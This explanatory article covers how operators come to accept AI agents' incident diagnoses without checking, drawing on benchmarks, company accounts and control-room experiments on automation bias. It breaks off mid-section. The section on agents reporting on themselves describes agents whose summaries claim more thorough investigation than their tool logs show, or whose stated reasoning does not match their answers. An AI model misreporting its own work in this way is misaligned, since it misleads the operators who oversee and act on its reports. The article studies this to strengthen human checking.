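# How operators come to accept AI incident summaries without investigating, and how unchecked diagnoses lead to later failures

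## How AI agents came to write the first account of an incident

An incident is an unplanned failure or degradation of a computer system that someone must diagnose and repair, such as a payment service slowing down or a website no longer loading in one region. The operator is the person responsible for the system at that moment, who may be an on-call engineer, a security analyst or a control-room worker. Until recently, the operator also investigated the incident. In many companies, an AI agent now investigates first and gives the operator a written summary of what went wrong. An AI agent is a program built on a large language model that can run searches and use software tools by itself. Its summary usually contains a diagnosis, meaning a claim about the cause, and a proposed action.

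The operator can check the diagnosis against the evidence before acting on it, or act without checking. If the diagnosis is wrong and nobody notices, the operator may make the wrong repair, the company may record the wrong explanation, and the original fault stays in the system, where it can cause another failure. Psychologists studied how people treat automated advice long before language models existed, and the experimental evidence is strong. Direct evidence on AI agents in live operations is much more limited, and most of it comes from companies that build or sell them.

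### The course of an incident

Running systems constantly record telemetry: logs, measurements such as error counts and response times, and traces that follow a single request through the programs that handle it. When a measurement crosses a threshold, monitoring software raises an alarm. In triage, the operator decides whether the alarm is real, how serious the problem is, whom it affects and which team should handle it. Diagnosis explains how the failure happened. Mitigation gets the service working again, often before anyone is sure of the cause, for example by sending traffic elsewhere or restarting a program. Repair removes the fault. The team then writes a post-incident review, also called a postmortem, to explain the incident and prevent another.

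In their survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) divide the work into slightly different stages (detect, triage, localize, diagnose, mitigate, learn) and note that a system can do well at one stage and still pass unsuitable material to the next. They illustrate the difference between mitigation and repair with a payment service whose new release never discards objects from memory. Memory fills up, payment calls slow down, the checkout program retries them, and the extra traffic slows everything further until an alarm fires. Restarting the payment service may bring response times down for a while but leaves the fault in place, whereas returning to the previous release removes it.

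An operator who restarted the program and saw the alarm clear would have some reason to think the problem was solved. Zhao and colleagues define the root cause as the first link, within the investigated part of the causal chain, at which an operator could have stepped in. An investigation that stops early therefore identifies a later link as the root cause.

### From anomaly scores to written diagnoses

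Zhao and colleagues describe three generations of software that helps operators handle incidents. The earliest tools turned telemetry into scores or labels, but an operator still had to connect the symptoms, find the cause and choose a response. Later tools also used a map of service dependencies to rank the likely sources of a failure, but they followed the same fixed procedure every time. The third generation used language models to write explanations. At first these were recommendations based on material that someone had already collected. One evaluation, for example, used the titles and summaries of more than 40,000 Microsoft incidents.

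Unlike these tools, an agent chooses its next query based on the last result. It might see slow responses, pull the traces for the slow requests, find that several services could still be the cause, and look up what each team deployed that evening. It can also stop and hand the problem to a person when the evidence runs out. This is roughly how an engineer investigates, and an agent can do it at any hour and on many incidents at once.

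### One alarm at 2:33 AM

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (August 2026) is a detailed operator's account by Somarouthu, a developer on the team that runs the servers behind Kiro, Amazon's AI coding product. The agent runs on the Kiro command-line tool, which Amazon sells, so the account is partly an advertisement, but Somarouthu is also frank about several failures.

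At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, an alarm fired because responses from one of the AI models that Kiro serves were stalling partway through. Monitoring software opened a ticket, and a dispatcher program started an agent session for it, as it does for every ticket. Each session begins with only an index of 107 playbooks, which are written instructions for particular situations, and the agent opens the one that matches. The agent then worked through five stages, which the team calls orient, measure, classify, rule out and publish. A standing rule requires it to test and exclude competing explanations before it states a conclusion. Somarouthu says one such rule did more good than any upgrade of the underlying model.

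The diagnosis was on the ticket 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm. It attributed the stalls to either a production bug or capacity scaling, ruled out the other explanations, stated that customers were affected and recommended an action. Each claim linked to the query that produced it.

The on-call engineer replied with one sentence. Somarouthu gives it as either "file the escalation" or "address the production bug", which seem to match the two explanations the agent had left open. In this account, the engineer's role was to read the brief, weigh the judgment call in it and decide. Somarouthu does not say whether the engineer opened any of the linked queries or whether the chosen explanation was correct.

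Before the agent, a person did all the work between the alarm and that sentence. A dip in availability might come from a shortage of capacity, a fraud attack, a bad deployment or a badly set alarm, and the evidence for each is in a different log with its own query language. Much of the skill lay in knowing which few checks to run first. The agent now runs them, and it sometimes investigates further than a tired engineer would. A week earlier, a similar alarm had looked like a capacity problem across a whole model. The agent matched every error to its routing record and found that 96.5% came from two of the isolated groups of servers, which led to a hidden bug in software the team depends on. Somarouthu concedes that an engineer could have done the same, but not on a weekend night across dozens of accounts. On some nights, then, the team would realistically get a shallower diagnosis without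 the agent, or none until morning.

Only people may resolve a ticket or change its severity. They also review the code fixes and new playbooks that the agent drafts, and correct its errors, sometimes after one has spread to several tickets. The agent only reads data in 96.9% of its tool calls. In a representative month, it completes about 250 investigations unattended. The median investigation takes 13.6 minutes, so the Sunday alarm took the usual time.

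### Four functions an aid can take over

Engineers who design automation for aircraft and control rooms have long needed a way to describe how much of a job a machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed that designers can automate four kinds of function, each to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. They also observed that automation changes what people do, as well as taking work away from them.

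Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, have built an agent named AI Operator that responds first to production alerts. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, reports that a person must approve the agent's proposed fix for critical operations, but the agent handles minor incidents alone.

| Function | In an incident | Kiro's triage agent | Google's AI Operator |
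|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Querying logs, measurements, traces and recent changes | Agent | Agent |
| Analysing it | Testing explanations and stating a diagnosis | Agent | Agent |
| Choosing an action | Deciding to escalate, restart, roll back or wait | Agent recommends, engineer decides | Agent selects; engineer must accept it for critical operations |
| Carrying it out | Making the change | Mostly people; agent drafts some fixes for review | Agent, with approval for critical operations |

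An agent's summary therefore covers all of the information gathering and analysis, and part of the choice of action. Companies tend to require human approval when the action is chosen. This protects well against reckless actions but less well against mistaken diagnoses, because a wrong account of the cause can still lead to a sensible, reversible step. For example, almost any approver would allow a restart of the payment service, even if the diagnosis behind it was wrong.

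The engineer who approves an agent's summary also sees less than the engineer who used to investigate. Someone who has spent an hour in the logs has seen the odd details that did not fit. A summary contains the evidence the agent selected, and the operator has to look up anything else. Google's designers seem aware of this. Another of their tools gives on-call staff a single lead on the likely cause, with suggested steps for verifying it and links to the relevant logs, but the staff still have to do the checking.

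### Complacency, automation bias and commission error

Three terms from the psychology of automation describe what can go wrong at this point.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper that develops a questionnaire for measuring people's tendency toward complacency, finds that most definitions of the term share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, monitors it less than some proper standard requires, and a performance failure results. The last element fits incident work badly, since a wrong diagnosis may do its harm weeks later or not at all. It is more useful to define complacency as monitoring or checking an automated system less than its known error rate and the stakes warrant, whether or not a failure follows. By this definition, an engineer who spot-checks one diagnosis in twenty might be careful with one agent and complacent with another.

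In the usual definition of automation bias, which comes from Mosier and colleagues, people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They rely on the automated advice instead of looking for evidence and weighing it themselves. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, repeats this definition.

Operators who rely on automation can make two kinds of error. A commission error is following incorrect automated advice, as when an engineer rolls back a harmless release because the agent named it as the cause. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not report it. An agent's summary can lead to both if it names the wrong release and leaves out a second region where customers are losing service.

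The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats complacency and automation bias as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central part, and reports both in experts as well as novices. The distinction is still useful because complacency is a habit, and a commission error is a single event that can occur without it. An operator could accept fifty correct diagnoses without looking at the evidence and make no error, while another might check properly but miss something subtle and follow bad advice.

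### What one sentence on a ticket can mean

Suppose the Kiro engineer wrote "file the escalation". The engineer may have checked the diagnosis against evidence that could show it to be wrong, perhaps by opening the linked queries and looking for stalls at times of low traffic, which would count against a shortage of capacity. Or the engineer may have recognised that the summary could be mistaken but gone ahead because customers were already losing responses and a needless escalation would waste only a little of another team's time. Or the engineer may have read a fluent, well-sourced summary and never considered that it could be wrong.

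The ticket looks the same in every case. It has an alarm, a diagnosis and a short reply from a person.

Of these, only the unquestioning acceptance is automation bias. Accepting a known risk can be good judgment when the agent has a good record and the action is easy to undo, but it starts to become complacency when an operator does it more often than the error rate and the stakes justify. Reading a summary carefully does not verify it. A careful reader may catch a contradiction inside the summary, but a diagnosis made without considering the decisive log can read just as well as one based on it.

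A count of human approvals does not show whether operators checked the summaries they approved, or why they did not. A record of which linked queries each operator opened would help show who had checked. It would not distinguish an operator who accepted a risk from one who never saw it, since neither opened anything. Someone would have to ask them, preferably before they learned how the incident ended.

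### How widely operators use such agents in late 2026

Large companies report using AI agents regularly during incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents at Google. They also compared incidents with and without the tool that offers on-call staff a single lead, and found that it cut the average time to mitigation by 10%. This is a rare controlled result from live operations, but it doesn't show how often the lead was correct or how often anyone verified it. *AI in SRE*, by Malesevic and Heiser, mentions that Google's agents also write handoff documents for the next engineer and first drafts of postmortems.

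Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is more reserved in his conference talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*. He rates Claude as superhuman at observing logs and traces but says it still struggles to tell causation from correlation when looking for a root cause. He also considers how to bring AI into on-call work without eroding human expertise. Papapanagiotou and colleagues, by contrast, call it counterproductive to preserve manual skills that cannot scale. The disagreement matters for checking because an operator who can no longer investigate an incident will struggle to judge someone else's investigation of it.

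Most agents in the research literature still leave action to people. Of the 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 only advise, six investigate with read-only access, and two can change a running system. Commercial products are going further. In *Introducing Devin Oncall*, Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) claim that their company's agent handles thousands of production alerts a day, and that engineers at one customer now review its analysis instead of doing the first investigation by hand. Another vendor, NeuBird, launched a product in December that makes an agent the incident commander and brings in people when it needs their judgment, according to *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026), which is sponsored conference coverage.

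The only industry-wide data come from surveys, and the surveys with figures on incident work come from companies that sell monitoring software. *SRE teams take on wider AI oversight in production* (Tarre, 2026) reports that half of the reliability engineers among 919 IT leaders surveyed by Dynatrace use AI-powered tools for automated incident work. However, 77% of companies hesitate to let the tools act without human approval, according to *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026).

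Splunk's survey is larger and asks more directly about diagnosis. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports its results, which cover 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries. Sixty-two percent frequently rely on agents to work out why their systems broke. A large majority say that agents help them spot problems sooner, although 14% say that recovery has become slower. Engineers use the term "verification tax" for the time they spend reviewing an agent's reasoning before they trust its answer, so at least some of them do check. But 56% of respondents cannot measure the quality of their agents' output, so they lack the error rate they would need to decide how much checking is enough.

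## Where agents' diagnoses go wrong

Researchers estimate how often agents are wrong by testing them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of incidents with known causes. The best agents of 2026 still misdiagnose many of these incidents.

An investigation has roughly four steps. The agent gathers telemetry, forms hypotheses about the cause, tests them against further evidence and writes up a conclusion. An error at any step can carry through to the summary.

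### Errors on the way to a conclusion

Telemetry is too bulky for a model to read in full. In Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025), a benchmark of failures in three business systems, the telemetry from the half hour around a single failure takes up about 2 GB. Gopal and Krishnan (2026) observed in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* that the benchmark's bundled agent often left files unexamined and tended to settle on the first anomaly it found.

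Many systems filter telemetry before the model sees it, and the filter can mislead the model. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis*, examined a common kind of filter, which flags any measurement that departs sharply from its values a few minutes earlier. In the benchmark's banking system, one memory measurement routinely rises and falls every five minutes, and the filter flagged it in 97% of fault-free periods. The component at fault was among the flagged candidates in 99% of incidents, but it had the largest anomaly score in only 8%. An agent that blames the component with the largest score will therefore usually be wrong.

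Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *From General Agents to RCA Experts*, describe an agent that found the right period but mistook a symptom for the cause. It was investigating slow responses in a telecom system and blamed a counter of network errors because it had jumped further than anything else. That counter is always erratic under load. The real cause was an overloaded processor in another part of the system, where the change looked modest in absolute terms but started from almost nothing.

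People make the same mistake. Huang and colleagues also describe an on-call engineer at a large cloud provider who saw database sessions drop from 391 to 52 and blamed the database. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that fixing the database had not helped. Processor use in a different component had gone from 1.6% to 98%, and restarting that component ended the incident. The failed repair exposed the wrong diagnosis, but if it had relieved the symptoms for a while, the engineer might not have looked any further.

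An agent may consider the right alternatives and still not act on them. Lee and colleagues collected 640 diagnoses from Qwen3-4B, a small model that a company can run on its own hardware. In every run, the model examined several candidates and how a fault might have spread between them. It then chose a cause that departed from that analysis in 68% of runs, and justified its choice by the size of the anomaly in 76%. These rates do not carry over to commercial agents, which use far larger models. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) covers six openly available models and 48,000 simulated failures. It lists 16 common reasoning failures and identifies some that predict whether the final diagnosis is correct.

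Written instructions can help, as Somarouthu found at Kiro, but sensible-sounding ones can also do harm. Gopal and Krishnan had told GPT-5.2 to prefer the component whose trouble began earliest, because causes come before effects. When they deleted this rule, fully correct diagnoses rose from 11 to 19 out of 78, and the typical error in dating the fault fell from 700 seconds to 34. They suspect that many of the recorded periods begin with leftover trouble from the previous fault, which the rule led the model to pick. This was a single run on one system, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

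### A lost cache that looked like a shortage of servers

Palcuie, the Anthropic engineer whose team keeps Claude running, gives the clearest example from live operations, a failure he has seen many times.

Claude writes its answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it needs the results of calculations on all the text so far. Those results don't change for text it has already processed, so the servers store them in a KV cache. The servers process the whole prompt once, in a stage called prefill, and save the results. After that, each new token takes only a little extra work. Without the cache, the servers would have to reprocess all the earlier text for every new token.

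The cache can take up gigabytes and breaks easily. When the servers lose it, they have to rerun prefill for many prompts at once, which takes computing power that nobody had set aside. On Palcuie's graph, requests roughly double when errors appear, and later both fall together. Every time he asked Claude to explain the graph, it answered that request volume had gone up, that this was a capacity problem and that he should add servers.

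A diagnosis of surging demand fits the graph, because the extra requests in a real surge would also overload the servers and produce errors at the same moment. Here, though, the loss of the cache causes both the extra requests and the errors. The graph doesn't show the cache, so nobody can tell the two situations apart from the graph alone.

Other measurements could distinguish a surge in demand from a cache failure. New customer requests rise in a surge but stay about level after a cache failure, even though the servers do more prefill work. An engineer counting new requests would have to exclude retries, because customers' programs often resend failed requests. The engineer could also check how often the servers found the stored results they needed. A sharp drop in that rate before the load rose would point to the cache. The order matters because a large enough surge might itself push older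 entries out of the cache.

Adding servers, however, would be a poor test of the diagnosis, because the new machines could absorb some of the repeated work and reduce errors even if the diagnosis was wrong. The team would then have paid for capacity it did not need, and the cache could break again for the same reason.

Palcuie says he has corrected Claude on this six or seven times. He can fix this case by adding a note to Claude's standing instructions, but he expects Claude to confuse correlation with causation in 99 other situations. He also thinks a new colleague would accept the capacity explanation immediately. He doubts it only because he has been through this outage so often, and he worries that engineers who rely on agents will not gain that kind of experience.

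### The fraud behind a server error

Palcuie's talk also includes a case in which Claude found more than he would have. On New Year's Eve, with few staff working, requests to one of the Claude models began to fail with internal server errors. Palcuie had already given Claude written guides to how a request travels through the system and where the company keeps its data, and he asked it to investigate.

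Claude traced the errors within seconds to a fault in the code that processes images, but that code had been running for weeks and nobody had hit the fault before. Claude checked several of the failed requests and found that each contained exactly 22 images. It then looked up the senders and found about 200 accounts that had started sending requests that evening, all with 22 images per request. They were among roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same period, at about nine a minute, with the same pattern of email address. The other 3,800 had never sent a request. Claude told Palcuie to stop looking at the server errors because this was fraud.

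Palcuie says he would have looked only at the errors and filed a bug for another team. He would not have called in the account-abuse team on New Year's Eve. His diagnosis would have been accurate, since the image code did have a bug, but it would have missed the more important problem. An operator who checks a summary only against a first impression could reject a diagnosis better than their own.

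For the cache failure, Claude interpreted a graph that Palcuie gave it, whereas on New Year's Eve it ran a series of queries, and each result gave it reason to doubt that the bug was the whole explanation. Palcuie warns that even when Claude can search for itself, it announces a single root cause when it has found three possible ones.

### How often diagnoses are correct

The OpenRCA benchmark contains 335 failure cases from a bank, a telecom company and an online market. For each case, the agent must identify one or more of the faulty component, the reason for the fault and the time it began. In January 2025, the best agent got everything right in 11.34% of cases.

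By August 2026, general-purpose coding agents were doing much better without special preparation. Huang and colleagues tested them on the most recent fifth of the cases, and GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, reached 44.9%. When the researchers added OpsHarness, software that draws lessons from earlier incidents with known causes on the same system, the average rose to 58%.

Other benchmarks use incidents staged on Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run programs across groups of servers. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) includes 59 such incidents, and the best model at its launch in May scored 47%. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol led Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page with 56.2%. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) staged 754 failures in two demonstration applications, an online shop and a train-ticket service, and compared eleven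 models.

| Benchmark | What counts as correct | Best result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA, January 2025 | Every requested item, with the time right to within 60 seconds | 11.34% | Microsoft |
| OpenRCA, August 2026 (most recent fifth of cases) | The complete labelled cause | 58% on average: telecom 72.7%, bank 64.2%, market 37.1% | Huang and colleagues |
| ITBench-AA, November 2026 | All the true causes; each wrongly named component lowers the score | 56.2% | Artificial Analysis |
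| Cloud-OpsBench, 2026 | Component and type of fault both right | 78% (shop), 68% (train tickets) | Wang and colleagues |

These percentages measure different things. On OpenRCA, an agent that names the right component but gives a time for the fault that is two minutes late can fail the case, although an operator might find its diagnosis useful. On ITBench-AA, an agent scores zero if it misses any of the true causes. If it finds them all, its score is the percentage of its listed causes that are correct, so an agent that names the only true cause and one component that was not a cause gets 50%. A score of 56.2% therefore does not mean the agent diagnosed 56.2% of the incidents.

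An average can also hide large differences between systems and between kinds of fault. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, make this criticism of three families of benchmarks, including OpenRCA. The 72.7% for the telecom system comes from only about eleven cases. In Cloud-OpsBench, GPT-5 diagnosed 88% of the easy faults and 89% of the medium ones in the train-ticket service but none of the hard ones, which are mostly performance problems. An operator who had seen it diagnose failed start-ups and missing permissions correctly would have little reason to expect these failures. Qwen3.5-Plus, the best of the eleven models on those hard faults, diagnosed 29%.

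Access to evidence seems to matter at least as much as the model. Lee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol a fixed selection of OpenRCA telemetry and no way to look up more, and both were fully correct in only about 10.5% of cases. Huang and colleagues let GPT-5.5, an older model, search the data itself, and it did about four times as well. The two groups did not use identical cases, but the gap is large. A longer search does not guarantee a better diagnosis. When ITBench-AA launched, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per incident and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%. Models that kept investigating tended to add symptoms to their list of causes.

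Most of this evidence comes from staged faults. Huang and colleagues came closest to measuring performance on real incidents, testing agents on problems that arose during changes to a large cloud provider's systems. They had 88 confirmed cases and, as with OpenRCA, kept the most recent fifth for the test, so the results rest on about 18 cases. Agents with no knowledge of those systems ranked the right cause first in 24% of cases, and OpsHarness raised this to 74%. They took the correct answers from the on-call engineers' feedback and the raw logs, so some of those answers may be wrong. They also ran the agents on stored data, and no operator had to act on the results.

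Security incidents need a different kind of test because an analyst has to reconstruct what an attacker did. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 229 questions about 25 attack scenarios, and on 135 alerts that they must sort into real and false. An answer is correct if it matches the solution that the researchers verified in the files. The researchers reworded many of the original questions because they gave too much away. "What is the IP address responsible for the port scan?" reveals that there was a port scan, so they asked instead whether there was any evidence of one. Operators can lead an agent in the same way when they describe an incident to it. Recent models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, did much better than earlier ones but still had a lot of room to improve. The test assumes that all the evidence is intact, but a real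 attacker may have deleted some of it.

### Correct diagnoses without the evidence for them

An agent can name the right cause without establishing it. For each failure, Wang and colleagues specified which facts an agent would need to see to justify the diagnosis, but allowed different ways of finding them. In one case, a currency-conversion service stops receiving traffic because its routing rule selects programs that carry two labels, and the running programs have only one of them. An agent has to read both the rule and the labels to confirm this. If it reads only the rule, it may still guess correctly.

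GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis without complete evidence in 33.1% of all cases in the online shop and 29.4% in the train-ticket service. It was right in 68% of the shop cases, so almost half of its correct diagnoses there lacked some of the necessary evidence. An experienced engineer might also skip a step when the pattern is familiar, so an incomplete investigation isn't always careless. But an operator who judges an agent by its past successes will give it credit for guesses, and skipping steps can produce a wrong answer when a familiar symptom has an unfamiliar cause. *DataTrace* (2026), which applies a similar test to faults in data processing, treats such answers as lucky guesses and notes that many correct answers in a successor to OpenRCA also lacked proper grounds.

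### What a summary leaves out

A summary can mislead even when every statement in it is true, because the decisive evidence may be missing. Systems often keep only a sample of their request traces, some programs record very little, and a company that rents its computing may have no access to the provider's own logs. Zhao and colleagues point out that reasoning cannot recover a fact that nobody recorded. They argue that the agent should then ask for another measurement or report that the evidence cannot distinguish between the remaining explanations. An agent that instead names the best-supported cause will favour causes that appear in whatever the company happens to log.

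Summaries also tend to reduce several causes to one, though Zhao and colleagues note that several conditions may produce an incident together. In their payment example, the faulty release filled up the memory, but the checkout program's retries made the slowdown much worse. If an agent mentions only the release, the operator gets the right repair, but the retries remain and can worsen the next slowdown. Palcuie finds that Claude also jumps to a single cause when it drafts postmortems, and he would not share those drafts unreviewed. Claude lacks knowledge that isn't in any log, too, such as why a team never tested its backup database.

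A list of rejected explanations would help an operator decide what to check, but many summaries give only the explanation the agent chose. *JustDiag!* (2026) presents a design for diagnostic agents based on the view that operators need to see the alternatives the agent considered and the contradictions that remained, along with the evidence for its conclusion. In one incident that Huang and colleagues describe, OpsHarness gave the on-call engineer three possible causes in order of likelihood. The engineer checked them in turn and found that the first two were wrong and the third, a fault in copying data between databases, was right. A summary with only the top candidate would have been wrong and left the engineer with no other cause to check.

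The agent's uncertainty can disappear in the same way. An agent may stop because it has settled the question or because it has used up its permitted steps, and its final text may sound equally sure in both cases. *JustDiag!* proposes that the agent record why it stopped. Palcuie's team tells Claude to insert a to-do for a human wherever it is unsure in a postmortem, and the document becomes official only after someone has resolved every to-do. He says Claude can notice its own doubts, but imperfectly. A sentence without a to-do may therefore still be wrong.

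### When the agent reports on itself

A summary usually covers what the agent did as well as the incident, for example that it examined last night's deployments, ruled out a network fault or restarted a service successfully. This account can differ from what the agent did, because a language model writes it in the same way as any other text. Operators may still be inclined to accept it because the agent carried out the investigation. They can check it against a separate log of every command and result, if the software that runs the agent keeps one.

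The benchmarks above score an agent's diagnosis, not how accurately it describes its own work. The available measurements of that accuracy are indirect, but they give reason for caution. Wang and colleagues judged each investigation by its recorded tool calls, ignoring the agent's stated reasoning, and found that GPT-5 gathered all the necessary evidence in only about 40% of cases. A summary claiming a thorough investigation would therefore have been false in most cases. The runs that Lee and colleagues studied show a related problem, in which the answer did not follow from the written analysis. *DataTrace* also cites evidence that a model's stated reasoning is often not the true basis of its answer, so even a clear and persuasive explanation may not describe how the agent reached its conclusion.

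The problem is more serious when the agent may have caused the incident. Zhao and colleagues observe that an agent's actions add another way for a system to fail. If an agent restarts the wrong service and then investigates the resulting outage, it may start from the same mistaken assumption that led to the restart. An agent that assumes it restarted the right service has no reason to check the restart, so it can miss the error without any motive to hide it.

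An agent that depends on the failed service fails with it and cannot report at all, so Palcuie's job includes repairing Claude without Claude's help when it goes down. An agent that is only partly working may still produce a summary, even though some of its queries went unanswered. To check whether the agent completed its checks, an operator can get better evidence from the log of its tool calls than from asking the agent, which would only generate more text. The log can be short. In Cloud-OpsBench, GPT-5 took between five and eight steps per case on average.

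## Experiments on whether people check an automated fault diagnosis

An operator with access to the telemetry, or to the log of an agent's tool calls, can check the agent's diagnosis. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology have tested whether people do this when they can open the evidence with a mouse click. They put students in charge of a simulated control room, gave them an automated aid that named the cause of each fault, and had the aid give a wrong diagnosis after a run of correct ones. These experiments are the closest laboratory match to an engineer reading an agent's summary, although they predate today's language models and the aid only named the fault, without giving reasons.

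### A simulated spacecraft cabin

AutoCAMS simulates a spacecraft's life-support system. Five subsystems control cabin conditions such as oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide, and normally run without help. Occasionally a valve sticks or leaks, or a sensor fails. A red alarm then comes on and a clock starts. The operator must work out which part has failed and order the right repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, after which the alarm turns green if the order was right. Otherwise it stays red and the operator has to keep looking for the cause.

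The aid, called AFIRA, displays a diagnosis along with the alarm. In its most automated version, it also carries out the whole repair once the student confirms the diagnosis. Before confirming, the student can test the diagnosis by looking at tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the last few minutes. Two to four of these readings are enough to confirm or refute most diagnoses. For the most complex faults, the student must also change a setting and watch how the system responds.

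The screen hides every reading until the student clicks on it, and then shows it for ten seconds. To measure checking, the researchers record each click between the alarm and the student's decision and compare the clicks with a list of the readings needed to check the diagnosis. A student who opens three of four necessary readings scores 75%. The students must also write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute, so they have to divide their time between checking and other work.

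### One wrong diagnosis after a run of correct ones

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports an experiment with 88 engineering students. The students spent about four hours learning the system, including how to identify seven possible faults without the automated diagnosis aid. On another day, they had to pass a 45-minute test of those skills. The researchers then introduced the aid, told the students that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them always to cross-check a diagnosis before confirming it.

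Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. All the students then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a final wrong one. The researchers had told everyone to expect five half-hour blocks of work so that nobody would know when the session was about to end. The table shows how many students followed the final wrong diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
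|---|---|---|---|
| Had never seen the aid fail | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Had seen one wrong diagnosis | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Students who had seen a single failure had a much lower error rate. The difference is statistically significant, but it is based on only eleven errors. The number of correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference. Among students who had never seen a failure, more erred after 5 correct diagnoses than after 20, although Reichenbach and colleagues had expected a long run of success to make people careless. With 22 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

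Most students checked the diagnoses. Among those who received 20 correct diagnoses, students who had experienced an early failure opened an average of 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. The more thorough group did not take significantly longer.

The students also rated how much they trusted the aid. An early failure lowered these ratings sharply, and they took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. The students did not check the aid less as their trust recovered. An operator's stated trust in an agent may therefore be a poor guide to how carefully they check it.

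### Three routes to the same error

The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis. The researchers then asked which readings the student had opened and what they had shown. By comparing the answers with the record of clicks, Reichenbach and colleagues could distinguish three ways in which the 11 students had come to follow the wrong diagnosis:

- Six had checked incompletely. They had not opened all the readings they needed.
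- Four had looked without taking in what they saw. They had opened everything necessary but could not report it correctly.
- One had discounted contrary evidence. He had opened the readings and could describe the contradiction, but followed the aid anyway and gave no clear reason.

Three of the four students who looked at the evidence without taking it in said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right. The flow had actually been much lower. Because the questions came after the decision, these students might have noticed the low flow and then forgotten it. Forgetting seems unlikely to fully explain their answers, though, since only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had trouble recalling the readings they had checked.

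In an experiment with another group of students, an even larger share of the errors came after complete checking. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave 42 students an aid, and 18 of them followed its one wrong diagnosis. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading needed to check it. The students who rejected the diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who accepted it did not. The two groups had spent about the same time per reading on the earlier, correct diagnoses, so this measure would not have predicted who would miss the error.

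These results suggest that a record of which linked queries engineers open is not a reliable measure of whether they checked a diagnosis. Across the two experiments, 29 students followed a wrong diagnosis, and 16 of them had opened all the evidence against it, so anyone relying on a log of clicks would have concluded that those 16 had checked.

### What the aid added and what it cost

Manzey and colleagues also had 14 students work without any aid, and 13 of them correctly identified the fault that the aid misdiagnosed. Only 24 of the 42 students who had the aid did. The wrong diagnosis therefore misled many students who would probably have found the cause by themselves.

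On the 18 earlier faults, however, the aid was right. Students who had it made almost no errors, while those without it ordered the correct repair at the first attempt about 91% of the time. Over all 19 faults, this works out at roughly 98% correct with the aid and 91% without it. If the aid had been right only half the time and the students had behaved the same way, they would have got about 79% right, which is worse than without the aid. They might well have become more careful after so many errors, but the benefit of an aid still depends on its accuracy as well as on how people treat it.

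Each of the 42 students used one of three versions of the aid. One gave only a diagnosis. Another added a list of actions for the student to carry out. The most automated version carried out the actions itself once the student confirmed the diagnosis. In order of increasing automation, 6, 7 and 5 of the 14 students in each group followed the wrong diagnosis, which is not a significant difference. But when the diagnosis was correct, students with the most automated aid ordered the right repair after 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 for the others, although all three versions gave the same diagnoses.

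Students also checked less thoroughly when checking took more work. They completed about 98% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough, and 91% when the check included an experiment on the system. With the most automated aid, they tended to open the readings but skip the experiment. Operators could similarly skip the decisive check during an incident when it takes more than opening a link, as it did in Palcuie's cache failure.

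The similar error rates for the three versions are weak evidence that the degree of automation doesn't matter, because each group was small. A 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder, which Manzey and colleagues cite, suggests that it does. Pilots in that study used aids that identified where ice was forming on the aircraft. When the aids were wrong, the pilots did worse than they did with no aid, and worse still when the aid also recommended what to do, as agent summaries usually do.

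### Missed alarms

Manzey and colleagues give error rates of 21% and 75% for two AutoCAMS experiments that the Berlin group published in 2008. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, originally reported the higher figure as 74% of 23 students. On average, these students had opened only 60% of the relevant readings. Four-fifths of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had checked incompletely. Over the first nine faults, when the aid was still right, they had opened about half of the relevant readings, while the students who later caught the error had opened 89%. In the 2012 experiment, earlier checking did not distinguish the two groups.

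An aid like AFIRA raises an alarm when something breaks and diagnoses the fault. Bahner and colleagues tested whether experiencing missed alarms makes people wary of wrong diagnoses. During training, half of the students experienced two faults for which the aid raised no alarm. The other half heard that the aid could fail but did not experience any failures.

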